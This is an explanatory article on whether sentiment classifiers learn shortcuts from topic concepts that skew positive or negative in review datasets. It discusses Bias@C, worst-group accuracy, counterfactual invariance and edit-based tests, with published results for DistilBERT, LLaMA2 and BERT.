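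Their results on SST-2, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, show why a large odds ratio should be reported with a count. The highest odds ratio is 14.51, for phrases such as "not enough" and "too much". The pattern matched only 0.8% of the negative texts, at most 20 of the 2,500 in the sample, and no positive ones. With no positive matches, the unadjusted odds ratio would be infinite, so 14.51 presumably depends on some adjustment for the zero. The association held on the second part of the sample, but its size is very uncertain.

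In a large dataset, by contrast, even a trivial skew can pass every significance test. If a fifth of Yelp's 560,000 training reviews mentioned a concept, a skew of less than half a point would be statistically significant. Setting a minimum odds ratio, or a minimum skew in points, excludes these trivial cases. Even then, a significant skew describes only the data, and a classifier trained on those data may not use the concept.

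All of these calculations treat reviews as independent, but reviews of the same film or business are not. IMDB allows up to 30 reviews of one film, so a few well-loved musicals could supply much of the praise for music. Suppose the 2,000 service reviews came from 100 restaurants, with 20 reviews each, and the labels of two reviews of the same restaurant had a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the positive share would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and its margin of error would rise from 2.0 to 4.4 points. Putting all the reviews of a film or business in the same part of the split is safer, because the second part then tests the skew on films or businesses absent from the first. None of this corrects for errors in the concept labels.

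### Why reviews skew

Customers choose whether to write a review, and those with an unremarkable experience have less reason to. This affects the overall mix of ratings, and it can also skew sentiment within a single concept. A diner who waited an hour for the bill may write a review just to complain about it, while one who got the bill promptly is unlikely to write one for that reason.

Reviewers' choices about what to mention probably matter at least as much. People tend to notice service when it fails and a film's music when it is good. Shoe size is a clearer case, because a buyer whose shoes fit has little to say about it. *Competency Problems* makes a similar point about single words: a correlation may mostly reflect how often words occur in film reviews. Kocak and colleagues explain humor's positive skew by citing psychological research that links humorous expression to positive emotion.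 These explanations are plausible, but the skews do not confirm them. Testing them would require data on customers who experienced the service or heard the music but did not mention it in their reviews.

A skew can also come from the type of business or film being reviewed. Yelp's reviews of airports and garages rarely mention food, so comparing reviews with and without food partly compares restaurants with other businesses. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 reviews, 6,000 are of restaurants and 60% positive, and 4,000 are of other businesses and 35% positive. Only restaurant reviews mention food, 5,000 of them in all, and they are as likely to be positive as the restaurant reviews that don't. The positive share is then 60% with food and 40% without. This 20-point skew would disappear if only restaurant reviews were counted, but a classifier trained on all the reviews could still use mentions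 of food to predict sentiment. Repeating the count within each type of business or film genre shows how much of a skew comes from these differences.

Dataset builders also affect the skew when they convert ratings into two labels. IMDB leaves out scores of 5 and 6, so a concept that people mostly mention in lukewarm reviews loses many of its examples. Zhou and colleagues counted three-star shoe reviews as negative. If buyers often give three stars to a shoe they call handsome but too small, that labelling alone would push the concept of size towards negative. Repeating the count without the three-star reviews, and then with them labelled positive, would show how much the skew depends on this choice.

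## Deciding whether a skewed concept misleads or informs

In the invented set of 10,000 reviews, 600 reviews that mention service are positive and 1,400 are negative. If customers mostly bring up service when it was bad, a mention of it seems a fair clue that the writer was unhappy. Whether a classifier should use the clue depends on how clear the rest of the review is and where the classifier will be used.

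Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the clue with the wording of a review:

odds of positive = odds among service reviews × how strongly the wording favours positive

Among service reviews, the odds that a review is positive are 600 to 1,400, or 3 to 7. Suppose a service review contains mildly favourable wording that is twice as common in positive service reviews as in negative ones. The odds rise to 6 to 7, a 46% chance of being positive, so "negative" is still the better guess. On a site where service reviews are evenly split, the same review's odds would rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, a 67% chance, and "positive" would be the better guess.

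The skew matters only for reviews whose wording is unclear. If 70% of the reviews that mention a concept are negative, wording that favours positive by more than 7 to 3 outweighs the skew, and wording that favours positive by 20 to 1 makes the review about 90% likely to be positive. A classifier that identifies sentiment well from wording therefore gains little from knowing the topic.

To see what is at stake, suppose every service review is unclear, with wording that points to the right label two times out of three. A classifier that goes by wording alone is right 67% of the time on any site. One that also applies the training odds labels every service review negative, with these results:

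| Positive share of service reviews on the site | Accuracy from wording alone | Accuracy with the training odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in training | 67% | 70% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% | 30% |

Using the skew gains about 3 points where it holds and loses about 17 where service reviews are balanced. If the classifier is used on a mixture of reviews from the two sites, using the skew helps overall only when more than five sixths of the service reviews come from the site that resembles the training data. Clearer reviews would shrink both the gain and the loss.

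A classifier could also keep the clue and update the odds, as Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022) propose in *Beyond Invariance*. Dividing the 6-to-7 odds by the training odds of 3 to 7 recovers the 2-to-1 odds that came from the wording, and multiplying those by the new site's odds gives the right odds for that site. The method needs no sentiment labels from the new site. It starts with the share of each combination of concept and label in the training data, uses those shares to calculate probabilities for the new reviews, averages the probabilities to get new shares, and repeats. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, the adapted models beat models trained to ignore the clue when the correlation at the new site was strong in either direction.

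The method assumes that people praise and criticise service in the same words on both sites. That is plausible for two restaurant review sites but less so for a restaurant site and an airport site. The method also needs a classifier whose probabilities are accurate, so that 70% of the reviews it gives a 70% chance of being positive are positive.

### When researchers call a correlation spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that very few of the 65 papers they reviewed relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead considered whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held on new data, resembled what a person would use, or caused harm. A sentiment skew in reviews that mention service could easily hold in next year's reviews and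 still be something a careful reader would ignore, so two researchers can agree on the facts and disagree about whether the skew is spurious.

Zhou and colleagues judge concepts by relevance, which is also how they chose them. They also require that a classifier without a shortcut give the correct label the same average probability whether or not the concept is present. The best guesser in the first row of the table would fail this requirement because it gets every negative service review right and every positive one wrong. Failing is a good warning that a classifier may do badly elsewhere, but it does not mean the classifier did worse on reviews like those in training.

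Kocak and colleagues argue that skews are worth keeping or even strengthening in two cases, one of which is when the skew matches human intent. Their example is the positive skew of humor in IMDB. Their argument explains why this skew exists, but not why a classifier should rely on it. The psychological research they cite is about people who express themselves humorously, while their concept label marks reviews whose main subject is humor. A complaint that every joke fell flat has humor as its subject, and a sarcastic review can be both funny and scathing. Someone who asks for sentiment labels presumably wants both reviews marked negative.

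Their other case is a classifier that will see the same kind of data after training, such as a medical model used only in the hospital whose records it was trained on. Bayes' rule supports this case, as do the image experiments in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025). Models that relied more on the background to tell boats from trucks had lower error on similar test images, but not on data in which background and object were independent.

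Even in a stable setting, strengthening a skew helps only a classifier that was giving it too little weight. For example, if the odds that a service review is positive start at 3 to 7 and its wording favours positive by 3 to 1, the correct odds are 9 to 7, so "positive" is the better guess. A classifier that counts the skew twice starts from 9 to 49, arrives at 27 to 49, and guesses "negative".

### Should any single feature predict the label?

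*Competency Problems* takes the much stricter position that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative texts, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. The paper concedes that the word is useful if the only goal is to label film reviews accurately, but argues that a high score earned this way reveals little about whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

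The paper models a skew as the result of discarding examples. It starts from a balanced population and supposes that a person rejects a text containing the feature with probability r whenever the text has one particular label. The share of the other label then becomes

1 / (2 − r)

For the service reviews, 70% of which are negative, r is about 0.57. Removing 57% of the positive reviews from a set of 1,400 positive and 1,400 negative ones would produce the same skew. Collecting more reviews in the same way would leave the negative share at 70%.

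Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words still leaves some spurious correlations. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative examples, yet a model can memorise the pair "very good" and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would prevent this but leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also point out that readers need default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift.

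Their objection is weaker against balancing a few concepts, which leaves nearly all the language of praise and complaint intact. Their point about defaults is stronger, because the service skew is a reasonable default wherever it holds. They suggest that a model abstain or ask for clarification when it has too little context. A service review with a 46% chance of being positive would be a good candidate for this.

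In another reply, *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two properties that the strict position treats as one. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label. A label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature does not change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may be informative, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

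He builds a small grammar in which reviewers discuss either pizza or sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the food correlates with the sentiment. The positive share for pizza is (1 + α)/2, so a share of 30%, like that of the service reviews, corresponds to an α of −0.4. Reviewers with other tastes could easily reverse the sign of α, but "amazing" would indicate the opposite sentiment only if the word changed its meaning.

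A feature can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. If half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones contain a negation, then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" alone predicts the label, although changing either one flips it. Counts alone therefore cannot establish that a balanced feature is irrelevant or that a skewed one is misleading. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a threat.

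Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this idea into a requirement on the classifier:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Here X(z) is the review as it would have been with topic z and everything else unchanged, and f is the classifier's prediction. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the prediction. They do not claim that every classifier should meet this requirement. They think it depends on the application whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict sentiment.

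### The mention and the opinion

"The service was terrible" names a topic and gives an opinion of it. Bad service can cause a low rating, but the word "service" need not. CEBaB's aspect labels (positive, negative or not expressed) help to separate the two. Abraham and colleagues compared pairs of texts that differed in only one aspect label and averaged the change in the star rating:

| Change to the review | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
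|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint becomes praise | +1.84 | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.72 |
| Complaint removed | +1.37 | +0.91 | +0.91 | +0.48 |
| Praise removed | −1.02 | −0.53 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

Removing a complaint about service raised the rating by 0.91 stars, and removing praise for it lowered the rating by 0.53. Commenting on service therefore has no fixed effect. If 70% of the comments about service in a dataset are complaints, adding a comment about service changes the rating by an average of about −0.5 stars (0.7 × −0.91 + 0.3 × 0.53). If only 30% are complaints, the average is about +0.1. These averages are rough because the two figures come from different reviews, but the change of sign comes entirely from the mix of complaints and praise.

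CEBaB cannot isolate the effect of a purely neutral mention of service, because reviews with such a mention get the same label as reviews that never mention service.

The distinction also affects how to interpret an edited review. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when someone replaces the feature, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. The name "Spielberg" scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. A model has to use "not", which scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency because a reader needs the word but cannot judge the text from it alone.

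A careless edit can make a mention of service look necessary to a review's sentiment, as the word "not" can be. In CEBaB's toy review of a restaurant with excellent lobster and a rude waiter, deleting the waiter raises the rating from four stars to five, but it removes the complaint along with the topic. Changing "rude waiter" to "waiter in a blue shirt" would remove the complaint but keep the mention of service. The rating would presumably rise just as much.

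Still, a reader has to know the topic to weigh an opinion. Turning a complaint into praise adds 1.84 stars for food but only 0.72 for noise. "Great food, terrible service" will usually earn more stars than "terrible food, great service", and a classifier that ignored topics would have trouble with such mixed reviews. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier that meets their requirement leaves out any part of the text that depends on both the topic and the sentiment, even when that part would be useful everywhere. The sensible aim is to stop a classifier from treating the mention of a topic as an opinion while letting it use the topic to interpret the opinions it finds.

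### Three ways a skew can arise

A correlation can be useful without being causal, as long as whatever produced it stays the same. Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, because the moon's phase affects both. Reviewing habits are less stable than the moon's cycle. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of such correlations, each of which could produce the 600 positive and 1,400 negative service reviews.

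A reviewer's sentiment may lead them to mention a concept. For example, an unhappy diner might blame the waiter, while a happy one writes only that it was a lovely evening. This skew should last as long as reviewers keep that habit, but it would probably weaken on a site that asks every customer about the service.

A common cause may drive both the mention of a concept and the rating. The type of business can be that cause for service, as it was for food in the earlier example, if airports and garages get low ratings and their customers write about the staff because there is no food to discuss. A classifier trained on reviews of all these businesses would then be misled by mentions of service on a site that covers only restaurants.

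Selection may keep some combinations of topic and sentiment and drop others. Perhaps customers wrote 1,400 positive and 1,400 negative reviews mentioning service, but the dataset's builders kept only long reviews, and most of the positive ones were short. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score within the dataset. This kind of skew disappears when the classifier runs on all the reviews people write.

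The counts alone are not enough to identify the source of the skew, but two further checks can narrow it down. If the skew disappears when reviews are counted separately for each type of business, a common cause is likely. If it disappears in the unfiltered reviews, the filter produced it. If it remains after both checks, it more probably reflects what customers choose to write about.

Grunenwald and colleagues planted shortcuts from all three sources in book reviews, news articles and film plots. They compared ordinary training with invariant training, which penalises clues whose reliability varies between sources of training data. In all nine combinations of shortcut source and text type, ordinary training was more accurate while the shortcut held, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and less accurate when they reversed it, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. These differences are probably larger than natural skews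 would produce, since the planted clues were artificial and most of the reversals were complete.

A less artificial test used actors' names in IMDB reviews, pairing Morgan Freeman with positive sentiment and Adam Sandler with negative. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it did not. With a strong penalty, accuracy was 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original reviews, which had no planted names, from 75.9% to 71.6%. Making a classifier ignore a clue can therefore reduce accuracy even where the clue is absent.

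### How to decide

The decision about a particular concept depends on where the classifier will run, whether the skew is stable there, and how much harm each kind of error does.

1. Specify the use. If the aim is to test how well a model understands language, a concept that predicts the label by itself is a flaw in the test, as *Competency Problems* argues. If the aim is to label reviews, name the site, the types of business and the period.
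2. Measure the skew there. Two people could label 200 service reviews from the new site, which would give the positive share to within about 6 or 7 points. Repeat the count for each type of business and for older and newer reviews. A skew from one dataset is a poor guide to another, as the opposite leanings of service in Yelp and CEBaB show.
3. Put a cost on each error. In the training set of 2,000 unclear service reviews, going by wording alone misreads 200 positive reviews and about 467 negative ones. Using the skew misreads all 600 positive reviews and none of the negative ones. It makes fewer errors in total, but all of them turn praise into criticism. A restaurant that uses the labels to find complaints may accept this, since a false alarm costs only a moment's reading. A site that ranks restaurants should not, because the errors would penalise those with good staff. With odds of 6 to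 7, "positive" becomes the better choice once misreading praise costs more than about 1.17 times as much as misreading a complaint.
4. Choose what to do with the clue. If the skew is stable and the errors are tolerable, leave it alone. If it differs between sites but is measurable at each, update the odds. If nobody knows where the classifier will run, or if misreading praise is costly, reduce its reliance on the concept and accept a small loss on familiar data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that equal-treatment rules may forbid the use of some features however well they predict, in which case accuracy does not settle the matter. Where a person can read the unclear reviews, the classifier can abstain on them.

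A harmful skew in the data needs no correction if the classifier doesn't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava found skewed word patterns in sentiment data, but their causal test did not show that the classifier used them.

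## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on the concept

The first place to look for a concept shortcut is the pattern of a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier trained on the invented service reviews, most of which are negative, labels these shares of a test set correctly:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions service | 88% | 97% |
| Does not mention service | 94% | 93% |

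When a review mentions service, the classifier makes more mistakes if the review is positive and fewer if it is negative. A classifier that treated any mention of service as a sign of a complaint would produce this pattern.

### Bias@C

Zhou and colleagues reduce the pattern to a single number. For each label, they measure how much accuracy changes when the concept is present:

Δ₊ = accuracy on positive reviews with C − accuracy on positive reviews without C

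Δ₋ = accuracy on negative reviews with C − accuracy on negative reviews without C

Here Δ₊ is 88 − 94 = −6 points and Δ₋ is 97 − 93 = +4 points. Either difference alone could have an innocent explanation. Reviews that mention service might be longer or more mixed than others, for instance, and so harder to classify whatever their label. That would lower both differences by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

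Bias@C = Δ₊ − Δ₋ = −6 − 4 = −10 points

A negative value means the classifier leans towards "negative" when the concept is present, and a positive value means it leans towards "positive".

Bias@C also reflects a shift in the classifier's predictions. The classifier labels 88% of positive service reviews and 3% of negative ones as positive, compared with 94% and 7% of the other reviews. These drops of 6 and 4 points add up to a Bias@C of 10. In a set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the classifier would label 45.5% as positive if they all mentioned service and 50.5% if none did, a shift of 5 points, or half of Bias@C.

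For datasets with five star ratings, Zhou and colleagues average the difference over all ten pairs of ratings, always subtracting the lower rating's Δ from the higher one's. This simplifies to

Bias@C = 0.4Δ₅ + 0.2Δ₄ − 0.2Δ₂ − 0.4Δ₁

where Δ₅ is the change in accuracy on five-star reviews, and so on. Accuracy on three-star reviews cancels out. The scale is different too. If accuracy rises by 5 points on the top two ratings and falls by 5 on the bottom two, Bias@C is 6, while the same changes with two labels give 10.

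### Balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy

An ordinary accuracy figure would hide the problem in the example. If 30% of the service reviews in the test set are positive, as in the training data, the classifier gets 94.3% of them right (0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 97). It gets about 93.6% of the other reviews right, so it seems slightly more accurate on service reviews.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the test reviews by whether they contain the concept, then randomly discard reviews from each set until its labels are balanced. Acc@C is the classifier's accuracy on reviews with the concept, and Acc@NoC is its accuracy on those without it. In the example they are 92.5% and 93.5%. They differ by only one point, even though Bias@C is −10, because the gain on negative reviews makes up for most of the loss on positive ones. The two accuracies measure how often the classifier is wrong on each set,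 while Bias@C measures whether its errors favor one label.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies in the table, 88% for favourable reviews that mention service. It doesn't explain why the classifier does worst on these reviews. A classifier with 88% accuracy in all four groups would have the same worst-group accuracy but a Bias@C of 0.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be large. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to detect toxic comments and divided the test comments into 16 groups by label and by the demographic identity they mention. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but worst-group accuracy was 59.0%.

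Worst-group accuracy is also noisy because the worst group is often small. In another of their tests, on pairs of sentences, the hardest group had only 87 examples, so one example changed its accuracy by more than a percentage point. BERT's accuracy on that group had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across three training runs. Taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies also tends to make a classifier look worse than it is, because the lowest score is often low partly by chance.

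### Fine-tuning on original and exaggerated data

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT and LLaMA2 7B on each original dataset and on versions with an exaggerated skew. To exaggerate a concept's skew, they removed the training reviews that mention the concept and have the less common label. In the exaggerated Yelp data for food, for example, every review that mentions food is positive. They updated all of DistilBERT's weights, but for LLaMA2 they used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Both models went through the training data three times.

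Zhou and colleagues published these Bias@C values, in points, in August 2024:

| Concept | Lean in the data | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, exaggerated | LLaMA2, original | LLaMA2, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
| IMDB: comedy | positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
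| Yelp: service | negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Yelp: price | positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Shoes: size | negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
| Shoes: color | positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Shoes: style | positive | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| CEBaB: food | positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| CEBaB: service | positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
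| CEBaB: ambiance | positive | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |

On the original data, both models have their highest scores on music and style, which also have markedly uneven splits of labels. Food in Yelp has a markedly uneven split too, but its scores are low.

The best evidence in the table is the change from the original to the exaggerated data. For each model, Bias@C moved in the direction of the skew for 11 of the 12 concepts. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.3%. The changes are not fully independent, so the true probability is somewhat higher. The comparison is also cleaner than a single Bias@C value because both versions of a classifier were tested on the same reviews, so whatever makes some of those reviews hard to classify affects both scores. A stronger skew in the training data therefore seems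 to make a classifier rely more on the concept.

The average change was 6.3 points for DistilBERT but 1.8 for LLaMA2. On IMDB and Yelp it was 2.8 and 0.4. The larger model has less room to show a bias there because it labels 96% to 99% of the reviews correctly. A low Bias@C on reviews that are nearly all clear is weak evidence of how the classifier handles unclear ones.

The effect can be very large when a model is poor at its task. Zhou and colleagues also tested models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where DistilBERT's accuracy was only about 60%. After they removed every training example about history whose answer was "no", DistilBERT's Bias@C for history rose from 5.2 to 50.6. LLaMA2, which was about 80% accurate, had a rise from 0.8 to 2.7. This fits the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, in which a skew matters mainly when the text leaves the answer unclear.

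Exaggerating the skew also made DistilBERT less accurate. Its mean Acc@C over the twelve concepts fell from 79.38% to 74.31%, and its mean Acc@NoC fell from 78.08% to 76.56%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the shortcut mostly harms reviews that mention the concept. But the average hides large differences between the datasets:

| Dataset | Mean fall in Acc@C, DistilBERT | Mean fall in Acc@C, LLaMA2 |
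|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Amazon shoes | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| CEBaB | 12.9 | 6.8 |

More than 90% of DistilBERT's fall comes from the two five-label datasets, and LLaMA2 lost essentially nothing on IMDB and Yelp.

Even the large losses on CEBaB are not all due to a shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues exaggerated the food skew, LLaMA2's accuracy fell by 10.5 points on reviews that mention food and by 12.1 points on reviews that don't, while its Bias@C barely changed. To exaggerate the skew, they deleted every training review that mentions food and has three stars or fewer. That left a smaller training set with too few low ratings, which would hurt any classifier. They don't describe restoring the size or balance of the training set, or running a control in which they deleted the same number of reviews at random.

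### When the bias has the wrong sign

Yelp's service reviews lean negative, so a service shortcut should give a negative Bias@C. On the original data it is positive for both models, at 2.44 and 1.41. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this, but their other figures help. With two labels, Acc@C − Acc@NoC is roughly the average of Δ₊ and Δ₋, so

Δ₊ ≈ (Acc@C − Acc@NoC) + Bias@C/2

Δ₋ ≈ (Acc@C − Acc@NoC) − Bias@C/2

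For DistilBERT trained on the original data, this gives:

| Concept | Acc@NoC | Acc@C | Bias@C | Δ₊ | Δ₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 88.49 | 91.24 | 3.70 | +4.6 | +0.9 |
| Comedy | 91.62 | 91.85 | 2.51 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Music | 91.55 | 88.93 | 12.07 | +3.4 | −8.7 |
| Food | 93.86 | 97.09 | 3.42 | +4.9 | +1.5 |
| Service | 93.33 | 97.23 | 2.44 | +5.1 | +2.7 |
| Price | 94.04 | 94.44 | −0.32 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

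Zhou and colleagues derive Bias@C from the idea that a shortcut raises accuracy on one label and lowers it on the other. Only music clearly shows this pattern. Comedy's changes are in the expected directions but tiny. For acting, food and service, accuracy is higher on both labels when the concept is present, perhaps because reviewers who mention something specific also say plainly what was good or bad about it.

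Subtracting Δ₋ from Δ₊ removes a difference in difficulty only if it is the same for both labels, which may not be true here. If praise that mentions service is especially easy to recognise, Bias@C will be positive even for a classifier that ignores the topic. This effect could also mask a real shortcut. If a classifier with no shortcut would score +6 on these test reviews, for example, the observed 2.44 would mean that a shortcut had lowered the score by about 3.6 points. DistilBERT can learn such a shortcut, since its score dropped to −3.85 when all the service reviews in training were negative.

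A single Bias@C value, including the high score for music, needs a baseline, which is the score of a classifier trained without the skew and tested on the same reviews. Negative reviews that mention music may often be mixed, such as a complaint about a dull film with lovely songs, and DistilBERT might misread them for that reason alone. Balancing the training data for music lowered DistilBERT's score but raised LLaMA2's, so even the baseline is uncertain.

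Music is also the only concept for which DistilBERT's score moved against the skew, from 12.07 on the original data to 8.25 on the exaggerated data. If most reviews that mention music are already positive, deleting the few negative ones hardly changes the training set, which may be part of the reason. The scores for the other two markedly uneven concepts also changed little, by 0.5 points for food in Yelp and 2.2 points for style in the shoe reviews.

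In CEBaB, by contrast, the labels are fairly balanced within each concept. DistilBERT's scores on the original data are all slightly below zero despite the positive lean, so there is no sign that it learned a shortcut. The scores of 7 to 15 appear only after the filter removes every low- or middling-rated review that mentions the concept, so they show what DistilBERT could learn from a far more lopsided dataset.

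### How much could be chance

Bias@C combines four accuracies, and the error in each adds to the total. If a group has n reviews and the classifier's accuracy on it is a, the 95% margin of error for Bias@C is about

1.96 × √[ Σ a(1 − a)/n ]

where the sum runs over the four groups. Zhou and colleagues tested on 4,000 reviews each for IMDB and Yelp but do not report how many fell into each group. The best case is four equal groups of 1,000. With an accuracy of 92%, roughly DistilBERT's level on IMDB, the margin is then 3.4 points either way. If only 400 of the reviews mention the concept, 240 of them positive and 160 negative, it grows to 5.7 points. On Yelp, where DistilBERT is more accurate, the best case is about 2.6.

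Music's score of 12.07 is well outside these margins. LLaMA2's 5.35 for music is also outside its margin, which is only 2.1 to 3.6 points because the model is more accurate. DistilBERT's scores for acting and food narrowly exceed the best-case margin and could easily be chance if the groups were smaller. Its scores for comedy, service and price are within that margin, so the puzzling sign of the service score may be chance. The drop in music's score from 12.07 to 8.25 could also be chance, since two independent estimates would differ by up to 4.8 points by chance even in the best case. Using the same test reviews for both makes the real margin somewhat smaller, but differences between training runs make it larger.

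Those differences are hard to judge because fine-tuning depends on random choices, such as the order of the training reviews, so a second run can produce a noticeably different classifier. Zhou and colleagues repeated their prompt experiments three times and averaged the results. For fine-tuning, they report one value per setting with no measure of spread, and they don't mention repeated runs.

Their BoolQ results hint that the variation between runs could be large. After training on the original data, LLaMA2 had a balanced accuracy of 67.8% on questions without the concept "country" and 72.7% on questions with it. For "history", the figures were 78.9% and 80.4%. A single classifier tested on one set of questions is unlikely to have produced both pairs, since its overall accuracy should be roughly between the two numbers in each. The figures most likely come from separate runs that differed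 by at least 6 points. BoolQ has only 2,393 training examples, so runs on the much larger review sets would probably differ less. Still, the consistent direction of the changes across twelve concepts is stronger evidence than any single score, except those for music and style.

### Changing the test reviews

Another way to look for a shortcut is to test the classifier on data without the skew. Kocak and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on reviews about the most skewed concepts, then tested them on similar reviews and on reviews about concepts with balanced labels. Accuracy was lower on the balanced set every time:

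| Model | IMDB, skewed | IMDB, balanced | Yelp, skewed | Yelp, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 84.0% | 81.7% | 94.8% | 89.8% |
| MPNet | 87.3% | 79.3% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa | 88.5% | 78.8% | 93.8% | 89.3% |

The drops range from 2.3 to 9.7 points. A shortcut could cause them, but so could unfamiliar subjects in the balanced reviews, because Kocak and colleagues chose different concepts for the two sets. A classifier trained on reviews about acting and humor might do worse on reviews about other aspects of a film simply because its training data contained fewer of the words people use to judge them. Testing on the same concepts with the skew removed or reversed would separate the two causes.

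All the tests so far compare one set of reviews with another, and the sets may differ in more than the concept. Editing a review avoids this. If a classifier gives a different probability after someone removes one feature from a review and leaves the rest alone, the feature probably caused the change. UNMASK, the procedure that Ravuru and Srivastava developed, automates such edits. It begins with the skewed patterns described earlier, which are short code tests, and then examines a trained classifier in three steps:

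1. *Look at examples that contradict the pattern.* If "superb" goes with positive labels, these are the negative reviews that contain "superb". A classifier that relies on the word should label more of them positive than it does negative reviews without it. In the service example, the contradicting reviews are the positive ones that mention service, and the classifier labels 12% of them negative, compared with 6% of the other positive reviews. A pattern goes on to the next step only if the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level.
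2. *Edit the pattern out.* GPT-4o rewrites the text with as few changes as possible so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The pattern's own code checks the first condition. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the other by labelling the edited text without seeing the intended label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to a limit.
3. *Measure the change in probability.* For each pair of texts, the shift is

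Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if the average shift is below −3 points and is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test. Each text is its own comparison, so it does not matter that some texts are harder than others.

The procedure can detect shortcuts where they exist. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it showed that BERT used 9 of 10 skewed patterns and RoBERTa used 6. When GPT-4o reduced the number of words the two sentences shared, the probability of "follows" fell by 11 to 15 points on average. Neither model appeared to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0. However, the test for that pattern had only 27 pairs of texts, which gave it roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

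### Why the sentiment result leaves concepts open

For sentiment, eight of the ten IMDB patterns and five of the ten SST-2 patterns had enough examples to test, and BERT appeared to use none of them. The average shifts were −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2.

All eight IMDB patterns had passed the first step. BERT overpredicted "positive" on negative reviews that contained words such as "superb", but removing those words barely changed its predictions. Presumably a negative review with "superb" tends to be mixed, and so is harder to classify even without that word. Like the first step, Bias@C compares different reviews, so a high score could also come from mixed reviews.

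Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected the null result because words like "superb" express the sentiment that the label records. That justifies not calling the words spurious, but it gives little reason to expect the classifier to ignore them. More likely, the test was insensitive. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so an edit that preserves the sentiment leaves plenty of other evidence for it. About four in five texts that match these patterns have the associated label, so most of the edits probably started from reviews that BERT already classified correctly and confidently.

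A given change in the odds shifts the probability less when the classifier is already confident. Suppose removing a word divides the odds of "positive" by 1.65. In a clear review, the probability falls from 99% to 98.4%, a drop well below the 3-point threshold. In an unclear one, it falls from 60% to 48%, which changes the predicted label. The average over mostly clear reviews would then be close to zero, even though removing the word changes the label in some unclear ones.

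The result is even weaker evidence about concept shortcuts. It comes from one training run of one model, BERT, and the patterns it covers are lists of opinion words such as "bad", "worst" and "terrible", not topics. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their procedure cannot detect topic shortcuts. They also had a person check 100 of the edits, and 94 kept the correct label, but none of those 100 edits came from the sentiment data.

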